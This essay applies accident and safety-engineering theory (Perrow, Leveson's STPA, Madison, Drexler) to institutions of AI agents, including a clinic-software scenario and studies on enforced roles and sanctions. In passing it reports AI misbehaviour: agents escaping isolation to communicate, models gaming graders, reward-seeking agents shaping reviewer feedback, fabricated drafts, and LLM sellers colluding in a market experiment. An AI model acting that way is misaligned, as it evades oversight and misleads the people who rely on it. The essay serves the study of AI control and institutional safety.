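| 0 minutes | Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2 minutes | Its duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
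| 3 minutes | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything |
| 6 minutes | Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 24 minutes | The Pentagon's duty officer called more senior officers into a conference |
| 26 minutes | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

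By the time of the senior conference, everyone involved already believed that the data were false. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) say that the duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off protective measures, so an aircraft took off. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. The bomber crews started their engines again, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reports that Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to stand down.

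Hart and Goldwater drew a much more reassuring conclusion than Sagan later did. In their view, the electronics had failed but the whole system had in a sense worked, because people recognised the error within minutes and prevented anything irrevocable. The staff's clues were that the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

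Two of these clues existed only because the chip was inserting twos at random. In November the warning came from a simulated attack and appeared at several command posts at once, and the military reaction went further. On both occasions, satellites and radars provided a separate check that settled the matter. Sagan thought that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. That is plausible, because a Soviet training launch had caused a senior-level conference in March 1980, less than twelve weeks before the first June alarm.

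The evidence on learning is mixed. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1981), Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that the November and June failures had been preventable. It blamed procedural errors and poor software design for the alarms, and fragmented management for the computer system's wider problems. GAO also found that the Air Force had accepted that system in September 1979 without acting effectively on earlier recommendations. In Sagan's terms, this looks like an organisation failing to learn.

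But after June, NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. In 1985 GAO reported that the false events were still happening, but the Archive cites nuclear-weapons analyst Bruce Blair as saying that the later failures did not trigger alerts. The military seems to have learned to react less to false warnings, though it did not learn to prevent them.

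### Could anything prove the theory wrong?

Sagan's book led to an exchange in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. In *A Strawman Speaks Up*, La Porte objected that Sagan had presented the Berkeley group's work as a rival, optimistic theory. Perrow welcomed the book as an improvement to normal accident theory, and La Porte and Rochlin wrote a rejoinder. The two sides were closer than they sounded. Downer points out that few critics deny that normal accidents can happen, and that they mostly disagree about how many accidents are of this kind and whether the idea is useful in practice. Haavik found in 2021 that the core arguments had barely changed.

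A common complaint is that nothing could count against the theory. If an accident happens, it was inevitable, and if none has happened yet, it is still to come. As with the Berkeley group's organisations, a long safe record may be luck, because a system with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year still has a 60% chance of lasting fifty years without one:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

Perrow made a firmer prediction in 1981. The American nuclear industry had already had at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents, and he expected about sixteen more in the next five years. This prediction is hard to check without an agreed definition of a near accident. No American power reactor melted down in the following four decades, a better record than the article would lead readers to expect. However, the industry also changed its equipment and training after Three Mile Island.

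Perrow later explained why few accidents become catastrophes. A toxic leak kills thousands only if the wind, time of day, nearby population and lack of warning all make it worse. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the one at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, but the other conditions were missing each time. This explanation is plausible, but it makes normal accident theory even harder to test. High-reliability theory has a similar weakness, because its supporters can always say that an organisation that had an accident was no longer highly reliable. Bourrier accepts that both theories apply to very few cases.

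Comparing similar plants to see whether the more complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents would be more informative, but researchers would have to agree on how to measure the two properties. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubts that they could, and in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) he calls the concepts ill-defined. For example, Perrow's chart places the assembly line among loosely coupled systems, but Downer, who defends the theory, calls it tightly coupled because one stoppage halts the whole line. Hopkins also argues that Sagan's additions replace Perrow's theory instead of extending it. If competing interests explain why an organisation has accidents, there is less left for complexity and coupling to explain.

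### Was Three Mile Island just badly run?

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, challenges normal accident theory's model case. He argues that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. Perrow wanted to shift the blame away from the operators, and Hopkins thinks this explanation does this as well as Perrow's theory.

Perrow's own article contains much of the best evidence for Hopkins. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut the emergency water. The core escaped damage because the plant was running at about 9% of capacity. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo went from one department to another for over a year, until a manager, stopped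 at the water cooler, said it was okay, or words to that effect. The company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and nobody had a reasonable way to analyse them. Some of the company's experts also feared that following the memo's advice would make the pressuriser fill. Perrow's argument is fair for the 2,000 reports, but the memo described the exact mistake that operators later made, and its authors kept asking for an answer.

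Perrow's stronger reply to the charge of poor upkeep is that Three Mile Island's condition was fairly normal for a complex plant, even with a leaking relief valve, a tank with a ruptured disc and a pump awaiting repair. Ammonia plants, a mature part of the chemical industry, averaged ten or eleven shutdowns a year and a fire every eleven months. If most plants are in this condition, poor upkeep does not explain why Three Mile Island had the accident, though Hopkins could answer that most plants are badly run.

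Hopkins has the better argument about Three Mile Island itself. Perrow conceded in 2001 that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The same article describes the "quintessential" system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. Three Mile Island does not fit that description, so it cannot show that a well-run plant would also have melted down.

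This leaves the theory short of examples, because Perrow also excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes. A better example may be an incident that Scott Snook studied, in which two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighter pilots flew past to look at them before firing. Snook traced the deaths to many small mistakes and to mismatches between the units involved, in an operation that had flown more than 1,000 sorties.

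### Accidents that come from well-founded beliefs

Downer thinks Perrow identified a real but small class of unavoidable accidents, and he adds a second class. An *epistemic accident* happens because engineers relied on a belief that was logical and well supported but turned out to be false. It can happen even in a simple system, and without an unlucky combination of failures.

Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 an eighteen-foot section of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open only one panel. The design could tolerate a crack of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around the rivets, but laboratory tests and decades of experience had convinced them that these grew slowly enough for inspectors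 to find them. On this aircraft, many tiny cracks along one row of rivets suddenly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

In Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident, which good management should have been able to prevent. Downer argues that no amount of care would have been enough, because the engineers' understanding of metal fatigue was itself wrong. He contrasts the two kinds of unavoidable accident:

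| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Same accident likely to recur | No | Yes, until engineers correct the belief |
| Effect on engineering knowledge | Rarely challenges it | Challenges basic assumptions |
| Value for learning | Little | High |

The crash investigators, however, called the airline's maintenance programme deficient, while the airline protested that the aircraft had met every federal requirement. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a false belief was reasonable or complacent, and a company facing blame has a motive to call it reasonable.

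Downer's idea matters for institutions that rely on new technology, including AI models, because making a system simpler and slower does not correct a false belief about how its parts behave. An institution could have simple procedures, follow all of them, and still have an epistemic accident because it trusted an audit like Anthropic's, which gave no warning of behaviour as bad as the break-ins.

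## The systems engineers' view: reliable parts do not make a safe whole

Engineers who design hazardous systems have criticised both Perrow and the Berkeley group, who studied systems that other people had built. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that the two older theories confuse reliability with safety.

*Reliability* is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses. An engineer can test a valve's reliability on a bench, but its safety depends on the plant around it. Plants of the Chernobyl design are very reliable by the first definition, with a calculated 10,000 years between failures.

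The loss of the *Mars Polar Lander* in 1999 shows how reliable parts can make an unsafe whole, since its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. Sensors on the legs were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the engines immediately. As expected, the legs also produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, but the software's requirements did not mention this. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

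A system can also stay safe when one of its parts fails. A failed chip caused NORAD's false alarms of June 1980, but officers could check the warnings against other data, and one broken part could not start a war by itself.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) applies the same distinction between reliability and safety to people. An operator who breaks a rule because following it would be dangerous is unreliable but safe. The operators at Three Mile Island, who followed their training, were reliable but unsafe.

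### The case against the two older theories

Leveson and her co-authors accept Perrow's point that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. They object to his treating these as fixed properties of an industry. Engineers choose how tightly to couple a design, and two nuclear plants can differ a great deal. Perrow's chart also predicts accidents poorly in their view, since commercial aircraft sit in its dangerous cell and have a remarkably low accident rate. (Their other examples are weaker. They mention the high accident rates of chemical plants as evidence against him, but Perrow put chemical plants in the dangerous cell too.)

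Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can often remove a hazard instead of adding a safeguard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

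The systems engineers object that the Berkeley group generalised from unusually easy cases. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control have stable, well-understood technology and plenty of slack, and in peacetime a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Most organisations have goals that compete with safety. Before the *Columbia* accident, for example, NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline.

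Even the sailor who can halt a landing is a special case, because halting it almost always makes the situation safer. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots could not have known about the other aircraft, so whoever designs the runways and procedures has to fix the problem.

The charge of confusing reliability with safety is partly a dispute about words, because what the Berkeley group called reliability is close to what Leveson means by safety. The criticism is stronger when it concerns remedies. Someone who believes that failing parts cause accidents will add backups and train people to follow procedures, and neither would have saved the *Mars Polar Lander*.

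### From losses to controllers

Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Her method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the outcomes to avoid and works down to the parts. Leveson and Thomas set it out in more detail, but the core is four steps:

1. **Name the losses.** The people with a stake in the system decide what they cannot accept, such as a death or a leak of private data.
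2. **Derive the constraints.** A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Turning it round gives a constraint: aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart.
3. **Assign each constraint to a controller.** The controller can be a person, a program, a department or a regulator. The analyst draws who can direct whom, and what information comes back.
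4. **Check that the controller can enforce it.** It needs the right goal, the authority to act, an accurate picture of the system, and feedback to keep that picture accurate.

The analyst then considers four ways each controller could cause a hazard: failing to act, taking the wrong action, acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping too early or too late. The *Mars Polar Lander* software had the authority to shut down the engines, but its information about the spacecraft's position had become false.

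Feedback is easy to neglect. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google give an example in an article for USENIX, a computing association. A Google program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and reduced the allowance of services that used less than their share. In 2021 it received wrong data about a critical service and calculated an allowance far below what the service needed. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody received notice. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. The program had worked as designed, so making it more reliable would not have prevented the outage.

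### A wrong dose at the clinic-software firm

The clinic-software firm most fears that a patient will take a wrong dose because of its product. The hazard is that a clinic's screen shows a different dose from the one the doctor entered. This gives two constraints. The screen must show the dose as entered, and if it doesn't, the firm must find out and correct the error before a patient takes the medicine.

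Suppose the manager agent decides from the wording of each ticket whether a change affects prescriptions and so needs a person's approval. A ticket asks for shorter numbers on the appointments page. The coding agent changes some shared code to round to one decimal place, the reviewing agents confirm that the change matches the ticket, and the tests pass. But the prescriptions page uses the same code, so a dose of 0.05 mg now appears as 0.1 mg, twice as much.

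No agent made an error by the standard it was given, and none had a bias or a goal of its own. Ten more reviewers comparing the change with the ticket would also have approved it. Checking each controller shows where the arrangement is weak:

| Controller | Its part in the constraints | Authority | Information and feedback | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager agent | Send every change that could alter a dose to a person | Labels the tickets | The wording of the ticket | Does not know which pages share the code |
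| Human approver | Stop changes that would show a wrong dose | Can reject a change | Only the changes labelled as affecting prescriptions | Never sees this one |
| Release agent | Ship nothing that lacks a required approval | Can hold a release | The label and the test results | Relies on a label that is wrong |
| Employee on duty | Correct a wrong dose in time | Can withdraw a release | Complaints from clinics | May hear only after a patient has taken the dose |

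The firm could use an ordinary program to trace which pages each change affects, and block any change that affects the prescriptions page until a person approves it. Another program could compare the doses on screen with those in the database and alert the employee on duty if they differ. Better still, the firm could give the prescriptions page its own code for displaying numbers. Changing how other pages display numbers would then no longer alter the doses shown, so the firm would depend less on someone noticing an error.

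The employee's authority to withdraw a release also needs checking. Withdrawing one might bring back an older fault or leave a clinic without its records, so the employee's situation is closer to that of the pilot at the busy airport than that of the sailor halting a landing. The firm has to decide in advance which state is safe for a clinic in the middle of its working day.

An MIT team found gaps like these when it used STPA in 2025 to study clinical software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The recurring weaknesses included unused or delayed feedback and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for.

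### Aligned models as reliable parts

On this view, aligning each model is like making each part reliable, and it does not make the institution safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that every AI in a system may behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a hazard. (Separately, groups of individually aligned agents may also misbehave together.) Jeffrey Snover (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that the usual idea of AI safety mistakes a component for a system, and he urges people to start building safe systems instead of waiting for AI to be safe.

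Comparing models to parts slightly understates the value of alignment, though. A valve only has to meet its specification, whereas an aligned model should do what people intend, including things they forgot to write down. A good coding agent might notice that the rounding code also serves the prescriptions page and stop to ask, even though the ticket didn't require it. But it could only do this if it could see that page, and the people who design the system decide whether it has that access.

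Alignment is also not always necessary. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the reason in its email to colleagues. Another model could screen outgoing emails, but this only makes a leak less likely, because it can miss one too.

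Doshi and colleagues instead use STPA to turn the loss of privacy into a requirement, then into a rule that a program can enforce. Under this rule, every event is private to its attendees, and no email may contain information its recipient should not see. A program outside the agent checks each action before it happens. It blocks forbidden flows of information, lets harmless ones through, and asks the user about doubtful ones. It can also require an action, such as notifying everyone when a meeting moves.

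The team tested a formal model of this design with software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. The team tested only the design and had not yet built the program that would enforce it. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since the program would let through a private appointment labeled as public.

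If the labels are right and the agent can't bypass the program, it hardly matters whether the agent is careless or malicious. Blocking unapproved changes to the prescriptions page would give the clinic-software firm similar protection. But no simple rule can decide whether the new dosing code is correct, so the firm still needs good judgement from its models or its staff. Doshi and colleagues expect the approach to work best for agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to state precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do. In some high-stakes settings, they would give agents little or no autonomy.

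### Hazards nobody foresaw, and systems that keep changing

One objection is that analysts can write constraints only for hazards that someone has thought of. Dulac and colleagues reply that a ship can carry lifeboats without a list of everything that might sink it. This is a good answer to Perrow's arithmetic, because although nobody can examine billions of combinations of failures, a firm can list a handful of outcomes it must avoid and prepare for them whatever the cause. It is a weaker answer to Downer's epistemic accidents, such as the one in which Boeing's engineers had foreseen a torn fuselage but were wrong about how cracks grow. Barrett and colleagues accept that no method of hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

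Analysts might use AI to look for what they have missed, but that adds another system to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI-assisted safety analysis tool whose developers applied STPA to the tool itself. They treated the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. They found, among other hazards, that the tool could email a report that still had unresolved errors.

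Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more accident scenarios than older methods do. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that traditional methods found, and many others. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google found hundreds of scenarios and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. However, these reports come from the method's inventors and enthusiastic users, and finding more scenarios does not prove that fewer accidents followed. A 2024 evaluation by aviation authorities, which MIT lists among its publications, identified limitations as well as benefits.

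A harder objection is that a capable model may change the system while people try to control it. Control structures decay even without AI. In Walkerton, Canada, about 2,400 people fell ill and seven died from contaminated water after the government closed its testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the ministries responsible, so officials lost the feedback they needed. At the clinic-software firm, agents make 200 changes a day, and any of them could create a new link between two pages. An analysis done in January might no longer describe the product accurately in March. The firm would have to repeat the analysis continually, or forbid agents from changing the parts of the system that the constraints depend on.

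The model may also influence the feedback. A reward-seeking agent that gives reviewers whatever looks correct shapes the information they use to control it. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that obeys its controllers only when this does not interfere with its own goals, and they warn that an AI may reason and act much faster than its overseers. Their detailed analysis covers people controlling a process that contains AI. It leaves out systems that modify their own training and interactions between several AI agents. They write that it is an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

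Systems engineers partly defend the use of control structures for AI. Companies already use them to let a chief executive direct thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does, although AI may differ from a workforce in its speed and its ability to deceive. If nobody can draw a structure that gives the controllers the authority and information they need, the designers have learned that they should not build the system.

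## The case that institutions can make up for imperfect models

Optimists about AI institutions argue that an institution may work well even if the models in it are flawed. Some courts and tax offices work well, though none has ever been staffed entirely by honest and competent people. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that alignment research has mostly tried to make individual AI systems reliable, whereas human institutions have long been built without assuming that their members are reliable. They allow for people having limited attention, limited knowledge and interests of their own.

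Institutional safeguards can work without anyone knowing what a member really wants. An auditor can compare a treasurer's books with the bank statements, and the treasurer knows it. Separating duties limits what one person can do alone, audits raise the chance of getting caught, and rivalry gives somebody else a reason to object. Developers cannot reliably verify a model's goals, so they need methods that work without that knowledge. Optimists also expect some of these methods to work better on AI agents than they have on people.

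### Madison's rival interests

James Madison made the best-known political version of the argument in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788. He wrote it under the pen name Publius to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed American constitution. He thought written limits on each branch of government would not hold by themselves. The branches had to check one another, so that rival interests would make up for "the defect of better motives".

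Madison argued that for this to work, each branch needs a will of its own. Its members should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay. He also wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that officials need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist when another branch oversteps.

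The clinic-software firm meets few of these conditions. Its reviewing agents run on the same model as its coding agents, and if the manager agent writes the instructions for both, the reviewers are hardly independent. The firm could have only people write the reviewers' instructions. It could also judge reviewers by the defects they catch instead of the tickets they clear, which would give them an incentive to look for the coding agents' mistakes.

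Madison also worried that a president with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A reviewing agent with the power to block any release could fail in the same two ways. Madison called all these devices "auxiliary precautions" because he thought the main control on government was its dependence on the people. At the firm, the corresponding control is the twelve employees who can overrule or switch off any agent.

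The part of Madison's argument that relies on knowing what officials want is harder to apply to AI agents. He could assume that politicians would defend their own power, but nobody can yet assume that a reviewing agent wants anything that conflicts with what the coding agent wants. If both want tickets approved, their ambitions won't counteract each other.

### Drexler's open agencies

Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed an early AI version in 2023. Much writing on AI risk had imagined one powerful agent that forms its own plans and carries them out. Drexler thought that people should instead organise AI for large tasks as an "open agency", with separate roles. To build a factory, for example:

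1. People state the goal, and several models propose different plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one.
3. Agents with narrow tasks carry it out in small steps, within budgets and deadlines.
4. Separate monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

In this arrangement most proposals are rejected, so one bad plan does little harm. The plan is also a document that others can read, whereas a single agent could keep its plan to itself. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler argues that this lowers the standard each model has to meet. A public chatbot has to behave well with millions of users who may try to provoke it, while a model that only compares factory plans sees one kind of input and has a few possible actions. Drexler thought ambitious work could then be safe even if the models only "usually do approximately what we want",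 which is close to the definition of a partly aligned model.

An open agency divides up the roles, but one highly capable model could fill all of them. Drexler asks for diverse proposers and critics, and the safety of the scheme depends heavily on that diversity. Whether copies of one model can check each other depends on whether they fail in the same ways. In an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a critic objected that splitting AI into services either leaves out what makes intelligence powerful or leaves the whole alignment problem inside one component. Drexler replied that collusion even between highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to arrange, so his argument doesn't assume weak components. That answers the worry about components conspiring, but a very capable planner could still propose something harmful that none of the critics understands.

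The proposal also relied on the language models of early 2023 having no lasting memory by default and, in Drexler's view, no goals of their own. *Role Architectures* concedes in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback could give models strong preferences. The later versions of o3, which mostly did whatever they believed their grader wanted, suggest this concern was reasonable. Drexler later restated the main idea in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which argues that structured workflows can steer even superintelligent capabilities without autonomous agents that have their own agendas.

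### What an AI institution can do that a human one cannot

**An institution can enforce limits on what each member sees.** Banks forbid their advisers to share clients' secrets with their traders, and journals ask reviewers not to find out who wrote a paper. Both rules depend on people obeying them. An AI agent works through software tools, so an operator can leave out the tool that opens a particular file. Waites argues that this turns a rule of conduct into a limit on what the agent can do. But the limit depends on the software that enforces it. During OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate.

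**An institution can give each task to a fresh copy of the model.** A human reviewer who approved Monday's draft may not want to admit a mistake on Tuesday. An operator can instead give each draft to a new copy that has no memory of earlier drafts and no pride or friendship to protect. *Role Architectures* calls these episodic tasks and recommends them because they keep behaviour predictable. It warns that lasting memory weakens this protection, and suggests keeping any shared records in a form people can audit. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident support the idea, because copies without the earlier history were better at recognising that the system under attack was real.

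**It can test the same member many times.** A bank cannot put a new clerk through the same temptation 300 times, because the clerk would remember. With an AI agent it can, and the copy it then puts to work is the one it tested. Suppose the clinic-software firm plants a dangerous defect in 299 test changes and its reviewing agent catches every one. If the true miss rate were 1%, a run that good would happen only about one time in twenty:

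0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

The firm could then be fairly confident that the agent misses fewer than one in a hundred defects of that kind. That confidence would not extend to other kinds of defects, or to an agent that can tell a test from real work.

These advantages are also cheap. Adding a reviewer means paying for some computing time instead of a salary, so an AI institution can afford checks that would be far too expensive for a human one.

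### Waites's artificial organisation

Waites, a researcher at the University of Southampton, built a system that puts the first of these advantages to use. It writes short documents from source material supplied by a user. It has seven kinds of agent, and three of them do the main work:

| Role | What it can see | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Sources, assignment, all earlier feedback | Writes and revises the draft |
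| Corroborator | Sources, assignment, draft | Rejects the draft if any claim lacks support |
| Critic | Assignment and draft, but not the sources | Scores the draft from 0 to 100 |

A draft goes to the Critic only after the Corroborator accepts it, and it goes back to the Composer if it scores below a threshold, usually 85. The Critic has no tool for opening the sources, because a reader who knows the evidence may fill in gaps that would confuse anyone else. The Corroborator needs the sources to detect invented claims, so no single reviewer could do both jobs well.

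The system ran 474 projects during January and February 2026 and completed 327 of them, at an average cost of 29 cents each. The Corroborator gave verdicts on 733 documents and judged 381 of them (52%) to be "fabricated", which in this system means that at least one claim had no support in the sources. Most projects with verdicts had both passing and failing documents, which fits a pattern of rejection followed by correction. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

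The most interesting case was an impossible assignment. A user asked for a summary of a literature review, with its main themes and conceptual frameworks, but the source was only a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets. The Composer made five attempts:

| Attempt | What the Composer submitted | Corroborator | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | Rejected | None |
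| 2 | A statement that the source did not fit the task, and a request for clarification | Rejected | None |
| 3 | A plain bibliography | Accepted | 28 |
| 4 | An explicit refusal to invent anything, with four alternatives | Accepted | 85 |
| 5 | A developed version of the refusal, with ways to prevent the problem | Accepted | 92 |

Waites attributes the result to a structure that rewarded honesty. The Corroborator blocked made-up claims and the Critic marked down honest but useless answers, so the Composer did best by refusing openly and offering something else. If this is right, it is the effect optimists hope for, because the Composer did not have to be honest at the start.

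Waites overstates the result by describing the refusal as something the system neither instructed nor individually rewarded. The Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication, and the instructions shared by all the agents told them to admit uncertainty. The feedback seems to have made the Composer follow an instruction it had at first ignored. That is still valuable, since people in institutions often need reminding of rules they already know.

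In the second attempt, the Composer correctly said that the task did not fit the source, but still received a verdict of "fabricated". The Corroborator had found no deliverable to check. In a well-run office, asking the user would probably have been the right thing to do, but the system does not let the Composer do that. The verdict shows that the 52% is not simply a count of drafts that contained inventions.

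### How much the study supports

Waites had no independent measure of how often the Corroborator's verdicts were right, since nobody outside the system checked a sample of documents. Waites treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of quality control, but coin tosses would also have produced a nearly even split. Over 733 documents, they would reject about 367 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so 381 rejections would not be unusual. The Corroborator was almost certainly better than a coin, because its written objections were specific. When it rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own memory, it pointed to particular features that the documentation did not describe. Waites notes that some of those features did exist, so a rejection meant that a claim lacked support, not that it was false.

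The rise in scores has a similar problem. The Critic is part of the system, and the drafting normally stops once the Critic is satisfied. Suppose that the Critic gave an unchanging draft random scores between 50 and 90. The first score would average 70, and the first score to reach 85 would average 87.5. The draft would then appear to improve by

87.5 − 70 = 17.5 points

without anyone changing a word. Real feedback probably accounts for much of the 25-point rise, but the study cannot say how much.

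There was also no control group. A single agent that wrote and checked its own drafts might have done as well, and so might a Critic that had access to the sources and an instruction not to open them. The second comparison matters most for Waites's argument that enforced limits work better than instructions. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, so the results may not carry over to other developers' models. People also supervised the work throughout, choosing the tasks, supplying the sources, reviewing the results and deciding when to give up.

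The system even drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. Waites discloses this at the start and has published the code and records. But during the impossible assignment the agents could read the theory that the paper was developing, and the Critic praised the refusal as "institutional design working correctly", so they may have been acting out the theory. It is some reassurance that agents in an earlier project moved towards refusal in a similar way without access to the theory. Waites acknowledges most of these limits and presents the findings as a reason to run controlled experiments.

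The study is therefore better evidence that such an institution is practical and cheap than that it is safe. But its central idea suggests a way to catch the wrong dose at the clinic-software firm, where every reviewer compared the change with the same ticket. The firm could give one reviewer only the screen before and after the change and the rule that doses must appear as entered. Without a ticket to compare against, that reviewer would have a better chance of noticing the doubled dose.

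### Rules with an "or else"

Waites's agents had no reason to resist the checks. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) plan for agents that do, and use incentives to make them obey. They borrow Sue Crawford and the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between a norm, which is a requirement, and a rule, which is a requirement with a stated consequence for breaking it. An instruction in a model's prompt is only a norm, and Pierucci and colleagues expect a capable agent to ignore it when the stakes are high enough.

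One proposal is a public list of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, with the conditions for moving between them. One program watches the agents' visible actions for violations, and another applies the listed penalty. Every step goes into a log that nobody can alter. Agents can earn back good standing, which gives them a reason to improve after a penalty.

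The condition for deterrence is simple. If *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected size of that penalty, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule, then obedience pays when

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

If cheating gains an agent $200 and the institution punishes half of all violations, the penalty must be at least $400 to offset the gain. If it punishes only one in ten, the penalty must be at least $2,000. An institution that monitors poorly therefore needs harsher penalties, and no penalty works if it never detects violations.

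Pierucci and colleagues rely on formal penalties alone, because AI agents may lack dependable equivalents of conscience and concern for reputation. They also claim that this makes large groups easier to check, since 50 agents form 1,225 pairs that might misbehave together, but the designers need to verify the rules only once. This seems too optimistic, because more agents may find new ways to cooperate that the monitor does not recognise, or larger gains that the old penalties do not outweigh.

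### The market experiment

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea by putting two AI agents in charge of competing firms that sold the same two products. In every round the firms chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose (a Cournot market). The agents could not talk to each other, and each was told to maximise its own long-run profit. They could still collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other, so that buyers would face something close to two monopolies.

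The sellers worked under one of three arrangements. Some had no rules. Others had a written notice that collusion was prohibited and that their decisions might be monitored. The rest faced the full institution, with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits and suspension as a last resort. The team paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other, and ran 90 markets under each arrangement. The team rated collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing how far the firms specialised, and how concentrated each product's market became, with what ordinary competition would produce.

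| | No rules | Written rules alone | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Written rules alone made little difference overall. They seemed to help with Grok-4 Fast, but two GPT-5 Minis colluded more with the notice than without it. Monitoring and sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. If the institution had no effect, a result as consistent as this in either direction would have a probability of about 3%:

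2 × 0.5^6 = 0.03125

Madison would probably have expected the written notice to fail, since he also doubted that limits on paper would bind. But the experiment counts fairly heavily against another of the optimists' hopes, that models from different developers would act as rivals. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Both sellers gained from dividing the market, so they had reason to collude even when their models came from different developers.

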